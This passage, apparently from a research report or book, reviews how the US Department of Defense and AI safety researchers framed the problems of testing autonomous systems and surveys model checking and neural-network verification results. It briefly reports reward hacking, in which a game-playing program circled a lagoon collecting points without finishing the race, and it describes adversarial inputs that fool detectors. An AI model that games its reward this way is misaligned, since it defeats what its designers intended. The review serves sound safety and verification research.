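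The working group called the fourth problem **human-machine communication**. Bornstein (2015), the head of the Community of Interest, used the same name on one slide of *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a March 2015 briefing to industry, and "Human-Machine System" on another. "Human-machine interaction" fits the content better, because the group's entry covers the handover of control and the interplay between operator and machine as well as communication. The group asked what could justify an operator's trust if testers could not try everything beforehand, and how designers should specify the information a machine must give its operator.

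The list was the judgment of specialists at workshops. The group offered no data on how often any of these problems had caused a failure or delayed a certification. The list is credible because it matches what NASA had experienced in flight, but it does not show which problem mattered most.

### Six gaps and five goals

The working group identified six gaps in the way the Department of Defense built and tested systems:

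1. **Requirements.** Engineers did not write requirements for autonomous systems in a form that testers could verify. They often left out assumptions about the environment, or measures such as how well the system should perform compared with a human operator.
2. **Models and standards.** Engineers had no shared way to connect models of the software, the physics, the people and the test range. This made it hard to trace a learning system's behaviour back to a requirement.
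3. **Test capabilities.** Test ranges and their staff were not equipped for systems that learn, and errors that came to light late in testing were increasingly expensive to fix.
4. **Reliance on operators.** Certifiers often assumed that a person would step in when brittle software failed. That becomes less realistic as software becomes harder to understand and operators are in contact with it only intermittently.
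5. **Checks during operation.** The operator was still the "ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism". The group wanted software that could confine a learning system without waiting for a person.
6. **Reuse of evidence.** Engineers argued by hand that each system was safe, and could often not reuse the argument for the next one.

The group then set five goals for research. The first was to develop tools that turn requirements written in restricted English into mathematics, so that a computer can find contradictions in them and generate tests. These requirements would have to describe the environment as well as the machine.

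The second goal was to collect evidence while engineers design a system. If they prove what each part does under stated assumptions, they can combine the proofs into a claim about the whole system and rely less on tests of the finished product. The third was to record results in common formats, from early simulations to final field trials, so that testers do not start again at each stage.

The group's fourth and most radical goal was to surround a complex system with a simpler mechanism that predicts trouble and forces the system back to safe behaviour. Engineers could then concentrate their analysis on the simpler mechanism instead of trying to verify everything the complex system might do. NASA had used a partial version on the NF-15B, whose limiter could disengage the neural network.

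The fifth goal concerned the assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe. The group expected that no single method would ever be enough, so someone would have to combine proofs, test results and run-time checks into one argument and check that the argument was valid. The group wanted templates that engineers could reuse.

Engineers often draw a development project as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. Together, the working group's goals would move most of the checking to the left side, before anyone assembles the complete system at a test range.

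The 2015 strategy does not say which goal answers which problem. The table gives the closest matches, going by the wording of each entry.

| Problem | Most relevant gaps | Most relevant goals |
|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Test capabilities; reuse of evidence | Evidence from design; cumulative test results |
| Unpredictable environments | Requirements that omit the environment; checks during operation | Precise requirements; run-time prediction and recovery |
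| Emergent behaviour | Models that do not connect | Evidence from design; run-time prediction and recovery |
| Human-machine communication | Reliance on operators | None directly |

Most importantly, the testing group set no goal for solving one of the problems it had named. The descriptions of the five goals don't mention operators, their training or their trust. The run-time goal would give a machine some of the operator's duties, and an assurance case is addressed to a regulator or certification board. Neither would help a soldier judge when to rely on the robot beside him. The department had not ignored the subject, since calibrated trust was among the aims of the Community of Interest's group on human interaction.

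The working group also considered treating machines more like people. It imagined that an autonomous system's past performance could build up precedents, as in case law, and that training could become a way to certify it. Bornstein's briefing describes a study of whether the department could license a learning algorithm task by task, using its training record much as it uses a human operator's. According to the briefing, the group planned no further studies of the idea after this one.

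### Where the list is inconsistent

The first two problems overlap, and the working group admitted that unpredictable environments make state-space explosion worse. If a tester lists five kinds of weather, four levels of light and ten levels of crowding for the delivery robot, there are 200 combinations. Adding twenty kinds of pavement makes 4,000. An environment that is varied but not unpredictable belongs under the first problem, and faster simulation would help.

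The entry on state-space explosion concerns known conditions that multiply. The entry on environments also covers unknown conditions, which nobody has thought to list, such as a new type of electric scooter that appears on the pavements a year after the tests. Faster simulation does not help with unknown conditions, because nobody has put them into the simulator. The two problems therefore deserve separate places on the list, though the working group did not explain why.

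The entry on state-space explosion also combines nondeterminism with complexity, which require different kinds of test. If a robot chooses at random whether to dodge left or right, a tester can repeat one situation a hundred times and count the results. A deterministic robot with a complicated neural network would respond the same way each time, so the tester needs a hundred different situations instead.

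The most serious inconsistency concerns current testing practice. The working group described testing "all possible states and all ranges of inputs" as standard practice in its introduction, and wrote in the entry on human-machine communication that certification currently removes the need for trust by exercising "all possible operational vignettes". Yet under the run-time goal it called the belief in exhaustive testing misguided, a few sentences after writing that "we attempt to prove systems correct via verification of every possible state".

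These statements are partly compatible, because testers can run every vignette, or short scenario, in a test plan without covering every state of the software. But the claims about all possible states are still false for any substantial program. They were also wrong for the military's unmanned systems, which had bypassed the formal test process, according to a Defense Science Board finding that the working group itself quoted.

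The inconsistency affects what the fourth problem means. Operators and certification boards had always trusted software that nobody had fully tested, relying on sampling, the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems. Autonomy weakens each of these grounds for trust, but it does not create the need for trust, as it would if testing had once been exhaustive. The fourth problem is therefore less novel than the working group suggested, and engineers can build on methods that already work for ordinary software.

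### The budget for testing

Bornstein's briefing includes a chart of the department's planned research spending on autonomy for fiscal 2015, which totalled $149 million. Taking the amounts in the same order as the areas in the chart's key gives this breakdown:

| Area | Planned spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human and autonomous system interaction | $73 million | 49% |
| Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence | $51 million | 34% |
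| Teams of autonomous systems | $13 million | 9% |
| Testing, verification and validation | $9 million | 6% |
| General | $3 million | 2% |

In a later briefing, *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*, Young (2016) reproduced the chart and commented that "only 6-9%" of autonomy development went to new methods of testing and verification. Young was one of the testing group's three chairs, so he had an interest in showing that it needed more money, but his range is consistent with the chart's low figure for testing.

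The chart covers only research. It leaves out the cost of running test ranges and testing particular weapons, and Bornstein noted that other Communities of Interest also worked on autonomy, so the department's total spending on testing was much larger. Within that research, though, the department planned to spend more than five times as much on making machines perceive and reason as on how to test them, five years after the Air Force had identified testing as the greatest technical barrier. The last of Bornstein's "enduring gaps" was the lack of a way to assess systems that "learn and alter behavior over time".

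The strategy had some influence despite the small budget. Young reported that by March 2016 the group was drafting a research plan that covered 18 projects, and that Britain's defence laboratory had used the strategy as the baseline for its initial engineering guidance on autonomous military systems.

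## Other lists drawn up between 2014 and 2020, and what the four left out

Between 2014 and 2018, at least five other groups of researchers listed the problems of testing autonomous or learning machines. Some advised the same military as the Autonomy Community of Interest, while others came from AI research. Their lists include most of the four problems, along with three that the 2015 strategy left out: wrongly specified objectives, inputs designed to deceive, and faults in training data.

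### Five lists

The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group first met at the US Naval Research Laboratory in April 2014. Its members wanted to know whether some branch of mathematics could ease their state-space problems, but produced a list of open research questions instead. They decided that autonomous systems don't really have "corner cases", the rare combinations that testers look for in ordinary software, because the whole system is "effectively one massive corner case". They thought the core problem was deciding how much evidence is enough to call something verified. Regulators already have thresholds for this, but the group called their foundations "murky at best". Nobody can confidently extend the existing processes to new kinds of machine without knowing why they work, which is still unknown.

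Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published their research priorities for AI in 2015 under the headings verification, validity, security and control. Validity is close to what engineers call validation. Security meant preventing deliberate manipulation, and control meant people could still correct a machine after it started work.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had five entries:

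- **Negative side effects:** a machine does damage on the way to its goal.
- **Reward hacking:** it collects its reward without doing the intended job.
- **Scalable oversight:** people have to supervise a machine without checking everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** it has to learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous.
- **Distributional shift:** it meets conditions that differ from its training data.

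*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists five challenges from the viewpoint of specialists in mathematical proof. A verification program needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It then reports whether the property holds, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. Learning makes all three inputs hard to write down. The system may change as new data arrives, nobody may be able to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic, and it is unclear how to specify a person detector mathematically. The other two challenges are building computing tools that can cope with the scale and finding design methods that produce a correct system from the start.

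The last list, in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), describes ten recurring challenges. The three worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The institute reports that their work became the basis of a training course for the Pentagon's acquisition staff in September 2019.

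The table gives each list's closest entry to each of the four problems and the three missing ones. A dash means the list has no entry devoted to that problem.

| Problem | Verification working group, 2014 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Seshia and colleagues, 2017 | Haugh and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | Finding faults in a large state space | – | – | Computing tools | – |
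| Unpredictable environments | Modelling what nobody yet knows how to model | – | Distributional shift | Environment modelling | Comparing AI models to reality |
| Emergent behaviour | Interfaces between modules | – | – | – | Emergent behaviour |
| Human-machine interaction | – | Control | Scalable oversight | – | Human trust; training |
| Wrongly specified objective | Wrong specifications | Validity | Side effects; reward hacking | Formal specification | – |
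| Deceptive inputs | – | Security | – | – | Exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Faults in training data | – | – | – | – | Verifying training data |

Some problems marked with a dash still come up in the papers. Haugh and colleagues don't count state-space explosion among their ten challenges, but they cite it as the reason testers need far more efficient tools. Seshia and colleagues discuss deceptive inputs and human drivers under other headings.

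Russell, Amodei and their colleagues did not list state-space explosion or emergent behaviour. They were mostly asking how to build a machine that does what people want, while the autonomy community was asking how to collect enough evidence to approve one.

### Objectives that leave something out

The verification working group discussed a robot that goes to the shop and brings back a gallon of milk. Fetching the milk is the explicit task. Not running people over is always an implicit task, and crossing the street may be one, depending on the route. A robot that brings back the milk but hits a pedestrian has completed its explicit task and failed an implicit one. The group noted that people can usually state their explicit goals but assume that others understand the implicit ones, such as "it doesn't count if the data doesn't make it back".

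Learning makes such omissions more dangerous, because a training program searches for whatever behaviour earns the highest score. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

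A community used to written requirements might miss this problem because requirements usually work differently from rewards. If the delivery robot must halt within one second, it either passes or fails, and it gains nothing by halting in half a second. Seshia and colleagues point out that formal methods typically use such true-or-false specifications, while machine learning uses cost or reward functions. A reward often has no level that counts as enough, so the training program keeps increasing it, even if that means sacrificing things nobody thought to write down.

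Validation ought to catch the error, but only if someone notices what is missing from the specification. If engineers derive the reward and the tests from the same incomplete document, the robot will do well on both.

NASA had already seen a version of this in flight, when the NF-15B's learning rule reduced tracking error by using up stability margin. The 2015 strategy noted a related problem, that requirements often omit assumptions, but it was concerned with requirements that testers could not verify. A robot can exploit an omission even in a requirement that testers can verify.

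Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each learned component. For example, a moving vehicle must keep a minimum distance from every object. This avoids having to define a person mathematically, but a delivery robot could meet the requirement by never leaving the depot, so engineers would still have to state everything else they want.

### Deceptive inputs and misleading data

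The 2015 strategy warned that people and machines in the environment may react to an autonomous system, but it did not list deliberate deception as a separate problem. Seshia and colleagues describe changes to a picture that a person might not notice but that cause a learned component to misclassify it. Haugh and colleagues give a physical example, in which an attacker repeatedly triggers an unmanned aircraft's collision-avoidance routine by creating the illusion that something is nearby. They think this might work much better than against a human pilot.

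Deception needs its own entry because an attacker can make errors that are rare in ordinary testing happen often. Suppose the delivery robot's detector mistakes a wall for a person once in a million pictures. A tester who samples ordinary streets could reasonably accept that rate. A thief who works out which pattern causes the mistake can paint it on a wall, stop every robot that passes and take the parcels. Haugh and colleagues note that attackers might also trigger a system's fail-safe behaviour, so adding a safety mechanism can give them another target.

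Faults in training data can be just as hard to find. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that seemed to tell American from Russian military equipment but had learned to detect whether the picture was brightly lit. They cite no source, and similar stories about tanks have circulated for decades without anyone tracing the original experiment. But if the American vehicles in a collection happen to be in bright light, a network can score well by measuring brightness. Testing it on other pictures from the same collection won't expose the error, because brightness gives the right answer there too.

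An engineer would not find this fault by reading the training program either, because the program could be working exactly as designed. Haugh and colleagues wrote, "If the intelligence is in the data, then so too are the bugs." They recommended that the Pentagon check training data much as it checks simulations, which it verifies, validates and formally accredits before relying on them.

### The operator, the certifier and the years in service

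The autonomy community paid more attention to how people would use the machine. Amodei and colleagues considered human supervision mainly as a way of giving a learning system the right feedback. Haugh and colleagues were concerned with the operator's training and tactics. Designers have traditionally left these until the basic design is settled. That no longer works when the machine is a member of the team, because its part of the tactics is software that testers have to examine much earlier.

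None of Amodei's five problems concerns the evidence that a regulator would need. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment that usually involves outside reviewers. A better training method might make a robot safer without giving those reviewers evidence they can use. Fisher and colleagues add that a reviewer may need to know why a machine acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored has a different fault from one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash.

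Military researchers also considered the evidence needed over a system's whole life. The 2015 strategy called for cumulative test records, and Haugh and colleagues listed changes after fielding as a separate challenge, because testers would have to predict what a learning system might become. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group noted that when engineers find a fault in late testing, they typically fix it without updating the original model or design. Because the parts of an autonomous system interact in so many ways, the repaired version probably needs verifying again.

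Some of the difference comes from the machines each community studied, since simulated agents don't need maintenance crews or certificates. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AI safety research as focused on agents in artificial environments rather than physical robots, and says this has led to a gap between theoretical and applied work.

### Who read whom

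The autonomy researchers could not have drawn on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out three years after the workshops that produced the four problems. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, analysed publications on AI safety and found that research activity increased significantly only from 2015.

Borg and colleagues did read both sides. They began their review with 14 papers, including the Air Force report by Clark and colleagues, the paper by Amodei and colleagues, and a paper on AI alignment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chosen for its "more philosophical perspective on safety". Over five rounds, they then searched the papers' references and the later work that cited them, and ended with 64 papers. They considered the Air Force report the closest to their own work.

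They had planned to sort the challenges in these papers using Amodei's five problems, but found that the five did not cover the literature. They made seven categories instead: state-space explosion, robustness, systems engineering, transparency, requirements specification, test specification and adversarial attacks. Their table of results lists Amodei's paper only under robustness, so reward hacking and side effects are left out. The alignment paper is not listed under any challenge.

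This is weak evidence that the two communities were working on different problems. Borg and colleagues only included papers about verifying or analysing the safety of physical autonomous systems that use machine learning, so their rules favoured one side. Their sorting is also questionable, because the same table doesn't list the Air Force report under state-space explosion, the first of the report's four problems.

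The review found that none of the proposed solutions addressed the three challenges in the literature that concerned requirements specification, a gap that matters for misspecified objectives. It also showed how much carmakers could learn from aerospace. Of the 64 papers, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly on neural networks for adaptive flight control, and 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mostly on cars.

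In the summer of 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, most of them in Europe and none a self-described expert in machine learning. Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge, with 29 calling it "extremely important". Adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent to them than the other challenges. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning.

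Haugh and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses seem to have learned about deceptive inputs from machine-learning research rather than from the AI safety lists. Their references include a 2013 paper by Google researchers and a software toolkit from IBM, both about inputs that fool neural networks, but nothing by Russell, Amodei or Seshia. But they call the references "selected", so they may have read more than they cited.

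Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between safety engineering and AI safety. The nearest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), maps co-authorship among researchers in AI safety and AI ethics instead. It covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 83.1% of the collaborations were within one field or the other.

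Whether that is striking depends on the sizes of the camps. If researchers chose co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would stay within a camp if the camps were equal in size, and about 82% would if one camp had 90% of the researchers. The study also found that researchers in different camps were farther apart in the network of co-authors. We can't conclude much from this about safety engineers, because they mostly publish elsewhere.

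For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, grouped papers by their citation links and looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Its three areas did not include certification or operators, so the study could not show how much AI safety researchers draw on work about either.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI safety is separate from traditional safety practice. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which maps the terms that occur together in the literature, treats the first as an extension of the second. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant" to AI, and says that accidents can have more complex causes than component failure. But *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that report, argues from the system-safety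 tradition that the technical discussion of AI safety still rests on misconceptions about safety.

By 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models had adopted the assurance case, a tool the autonomy community had recommended in 2015. They usually called it a "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that their version departs from many of the basic methods of safety-critical industries and is less effective as a result.

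## State-space explosion: proving what a system will do

Suppose ten conditions, such as light, rain and parcel weight, affect the delivery robot, and each can take ten values. That gives ten billion combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years.

A few added conditions can cancel the gain from faster testing. A million simulators running in parallel would finish in under three hours, but six more conditions with ten values each would bring the time back to 317 years. Memory also multiplies the cases, as the Department of Defense warned in the 2015 strategy. If the robot's choice depends on its current situation and the two before it, ten billion situations become 10^30 sequences. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 32 trillion years.

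Engineers can sometimes avoid state-space explosion by proving that a property holds in every case without trying each one. They have proved properties of circuits and ordinary software this way for decades. Proofs about trained networks are newer and cover much less.

### Model checking

Model checking, the exhaustive search that NASA applied to part of its Remote Agent software, dates from the early 1980s. Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel hatch, and its wheels must never turn while the hatch is open. A simple model has three yes-or-no variables: whether the wheels are turning, whether the hatch is open, and whether a customer's request to unlock it is waiting. That makes eight states, and the checker explores them like this:

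1. It starts from the initial state, with the wheels stopped, the hatch closed and no request waiting.
2. It works out every state that could come next. A customer might send a request, or the robot might drive off.
3. It checks each new state against the property and adds it to a list.
4. It does the same from every state on the list, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states.

Suppose the robot's software checks that the wheels are stopped when a request arrives, but not when the hatch opens. The checker will print a counterexample in which a request arrives while the robot is parked, the robot sets off, and the hatch then opens. If the checker runs out of new states without finding a counterexample, the property holds for every order of events in the model, however long the robot runs.

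Ten such robots sharing a pavement have 8^10 combined states, or about a billion. By the late 1980s specialists were calling this growth "state explosion", and autonomy researchers later gave the first of their four problems almost the same name. The specialists found three main remedies.

**Symbolic representation** replaces lists of states with formulas. The formula "hatch closed" describes half the combinations of values in the model, whether there are eight or eight trillion. The checker can then work out the next states for a whole set of states at once. This works well when the formulas stay short, but sometimes they grow long.

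**Abstraction** leaves out details that don't affect the property. For example, the hatch model records whether the wheels are turning but not how fast. If the simplified model allows everything the real robot can do, a proof about the model also holds for the robot. The model may also allow things the robot can't do, which produces false alarms. An engineer can also leave out too much, which is how the group that checked Remote Agent missed its deadlock.

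**Checking parts separately** avoids having to check every combination of their states. One proof might show that the brakes stop the robot in time, assuming that the detector reports any person within three metres. Another proof then has to show that the detector does so.

Model checking is now routine in the design of integrated circuits, according to Seshia and colleagues. For software, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) covers the 15th competition among verification tools, which included a Huawei-sponsored demonstration category on concurrent programs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of model checking on Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant robot whose behaviour follows groups of high-level rules. It also describes support for verifying behaviours that users add.

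These methods suit systems with a well-defined boundary. To verify a device driver, an engineer can assume that the rest of the computer may do almost anything the interface permits, and still get a useful answer. Seshia and colleagues warn that this assumption fails in traffic. If the model allows pedestrians to do anything, the checker reports too many impossible accidents to be useful.

### Proving something about a trained network

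The rules of a robot like Care-O-bot refer to things that people can name. But people usually don't know what the intermediate values in a trained network mean, so an engineer can't easily tell which details to leave out or write down what one part of the network may assume about another.

*Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, an undated Pentagon web page, says that formal methods for finite-state systems "do not extend to" unmanned systems in unstructured environments. That was a fair judgment of the older methods, but researchers have since developed others specifically for networks.

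Neural-network verifiers state a property as limits that the output must stay within for every input in certain ranges. They also exploit the simplicity of a common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, in which case the unit is "on". Otherwise it outputs zero and is "off". If a verifier fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

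A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose it sets the delivery robot's speed from the distance x to the nearest person, in metres:

- Unit 1 outputs x − 1 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Unit 2 outputs x − 2 if that is positive, and otherwise 0.
- The speed, in metres per second, is unit 1 minus unit 2.

The verifier must prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 at any distance from 0 to 4 metres. It first propagates bounds through the network. Unit 1 outputs between 0 and 3, and unit 2 between 0 and 2, so the speed must lie between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper bound of 3 combines unit 1's output at 4 metres with unit 2's output at 2 metres or less, and a person can't be at both distances at once.

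The verifier therefore splits the problem on whether unit 2 is on:

| Unit 2 | Distance | Unit 1 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 to 2 m | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| On | 2 to 4 m | x − 1 | (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1 |

The speed never exceeds 1 in either case, so the property holds for all the infinitely many distances between 0 and 4 metres. The second row works only because the verifier keeps a formula for each unit, which lets x cancel out. If it kept only the ranges, it would get an upper bound of 3 again. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier would have found a counterexample, such as a distance of 3 metres.

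Splitting makes large networks slow to verify. Two units have at most four on-off patterns, and each further unit can double the number. In practice many patterns are impossible, as here, where unit 2 can't be on while unit 1 is off. A narrower input range can also reduce splitting. For distances from 0 to 1.5 metres, unit 2 is always off, and the verifier needs no split.

But no known method avoids explosive growth on every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that network verification is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

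### The collision-avoidance networks of 2017

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues applied this approach to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five pieces of advice about turning, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

With 300 units there are up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier that delayed splitting units into on and off cases for as long as possible. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

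The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. The 2025 competition checked four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, making 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the seven tools settled every check, one of them without a graphics processor. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is an input for which the network breaks the stated condition, which doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

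### How far verifiers have come

The competition has run every year since 2020. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 checks in the main track, or 95%. That figure overstates what the best tools can do, because 1,080 of the checks concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those checks, the share is 92%.

The results for particular tasks are more informative. This table gives the winner's results on six tasks, some of them from a second track of less widely supported problems.

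| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Images, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

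The tools had 20 seconds for each sentence, 100 seconds for each image in the transformer and 100-category tasks, and 480 seconds for each traffic sign. The time limits for any one task could total at most six hours.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled all 18 checks on a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the checks on the large network involved changing only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind large language models, also use more complicated arithmetic than on-off units. The people who set the transformer task had also removed images that a simple method could verify, leaving only harder ones.

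The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for anyone building a delivery robot. The best of the three networks recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary testing. But in 43 of the 45 checks, the verifier found a slightly altered picture that the network got wrong, and it did not prove any of the networks reliable on any of the chosen pictures. The networks were unusual in that nearly all their weights were +1 or −1, so the result may not carry over to others, but it shows that a good test score does not guarantee that a network will recognise slightly altered signs.

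Verifiers also make mistakes. One task in 2025 had 50 properties, all false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. The winner found counterexamples to all 50, but two other tools reported that they had proved 12 and 18 of the properties. Kaulen and colleagues want each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, but they call this "a longer term goal".

Rounding causes a subtler error because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe stricter rules for such borderline cases but acknowledge that the rules can't eliminate the problem. The 2026 competition drew eleven teams and adopted a new format that can express properties involving several networks at once.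 α,β-CROWN won again. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification "an open problem".

### Small regions and short horizons

Most proofs about image networks cover only small changes to a single picture. In the transformer task, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another task had 100 checks on an indoor robot's camera, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of them, but a delivery robot's camera shakes far more than these checks covered whenever it crosses a paving stone.

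The grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels in the earlier example has about 10^24,082 possible forms. If a verifier allows each pixel to stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, a single proof covers about 10^4,771 of them. That is far more than anyone could test, but only about one in 10^19,311 of the possible pictures. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but they also include pictures of every other street, person and kind of weather that the robot will see.

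A proof about a network also doesn't establish what the whole robot will do. The network's output moves the robot, which changes the network's next input, forming a closed loop. To verify the loop, a tool starts with a range of positions and speeds and calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach one step later. It then repeats this for each step. Each region has to be slightly too large to make sure it includes every reachable state, so the errors can build up.

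Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems in 2026, most of them with small controllers and short time spans. In one problem, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units keeps a car at a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. CORA could not settle a spacecraft docking problem that lasts 40 seconds. The simulated flights looked stable, but the region it calculated "explodes over time", which is a different form of state-space explosion.

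The same report includes a system related to ACAS Xu, whose networks tell a pilot to climb or descend. CORA's developers tried four initial climb rates. CORA proved that two were safe for ten seconds if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but only one if the pilot made the worst permitted choice. In every other case, it found a simulated near-collision.

Engineers can make these proofs easier by training the controller with verification in mind. For a robot that has to steer round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of possible states instead of single points. This is probably the most practical remedy so far, though the robot was a simplified model with four variables.

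Proofs about larger systems are partial. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes. Engineers verified the networks that interpret the sonar images, but only some aspects of the closed loop.

### What is a pedestrian?

Engineers can often state precisely how conventional machinery must behave. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 research poster from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a tank whose pump must be on and whose valve must be closed while its low-level sensor is off. A tool called SpeAR turns such sentences into logic. The laboratory had applied its sentence patterns to 90% of the requirements for AutoGCAS, which pulls up fighter jets that are about to hit the ground.

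The rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, is harder to verify than it looks. Seeing involves pixels, deciding involves a category such as "pedestrian", and stopping involves speed and friction. Engineers may be able to verify each of these in its own terms, but connecting them is much harder. They would need a formula that picks out every picture of a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, people in carnival costumes and people half hidden by a van, and excludes all other pictures. Engineers train detectors because they don't have such a formula.

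The military version is even harder, because whether a man with a rifle is a threat may depend on his intentions and the rules of engagement, which the image doesn't show.

Researchers mostly use a substitute property, that small changes to a picture should not change its label. It is easy to write down, but a network can satisfy it while being consistently wrong. If the detector labels a child as a lamp post, a proof may show only that it will keep doing so when the light changes slightly.

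Another substitute is to replace the camera with a second network. In one of the 2025 tasks, a network generated road pictures from a chosen distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier then checked whether another network recovered roughly the right distance from those pictures. Three tools settled all 21 checks. Using a generator gives "distance to the vehicle" a precise meaning and reduces thousands of pixels to five numbers. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that real roads look like them.

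Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle. This only moves the difficulty into the model of the camera and the street, because the proof must still relate pixels to distances.

### Whether AI or quantum computers make proofs cheaper

AI systems can now write long proofs that a separate program checks line by line, so nobody has to trust the AI. This should make it easier to verify software that engineers can already specify, such as the robot's hatch controller. There is little sign yet that it has helped with learned controllers. The seven tools ranked in the 2025 network competition relied on bounds, search or sampling, and the four closed-loop tools of 2026 relied mainly on calculating reachable regions. None of their developers described using AI to write the proofs.

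It is also hard to write a proof about a trained network. Mathematicians look for a reason that covers all cases at once, but a trained network may not have one. A proof may have to work through millions of on-off patterns, and an AI that writes proofs faster doesn't reduce that number. The AI also can't determine whether "stays within ten feet of the label" is what the robot's owner meant by safe.

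Military researchers had earlier hoped that quantum computers would help, an idea dating from 2010. The Pentagon's web page lists quantum verification and monitors that watch a system as it runs as possible alternatives to conventional proof. One version used quantum annealing, in which a physical device tends to settle into a low-energy state. Engineers would encode the problem so that the lowest-energy state represents a violation of the property. In 2016 the Air Force Research Laboratory still listed work with Lockheed Martin on quantum annealing for control systems as a future task. The work does not seem to have led to a method in regular use.

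A quantum annealer can settle into the wrong state, so failing to find a violation does not prove that there is none. A more general quantum computer could search an unstructured list of N cases in about √N steps. That is a big improvement, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a network with 2^300 possible patterns, the search would take about 2^150 steps, or roughly 10^45.

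## State-space explosion: testing a sample

Proofs about learned components cover so little that most evidence about a complete machine still comes from tests. A sample of tests can give an upper bound on how often the delivery robot fails. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the state space, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents for a large country as for a small one.

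### How much testing without a failure is enough

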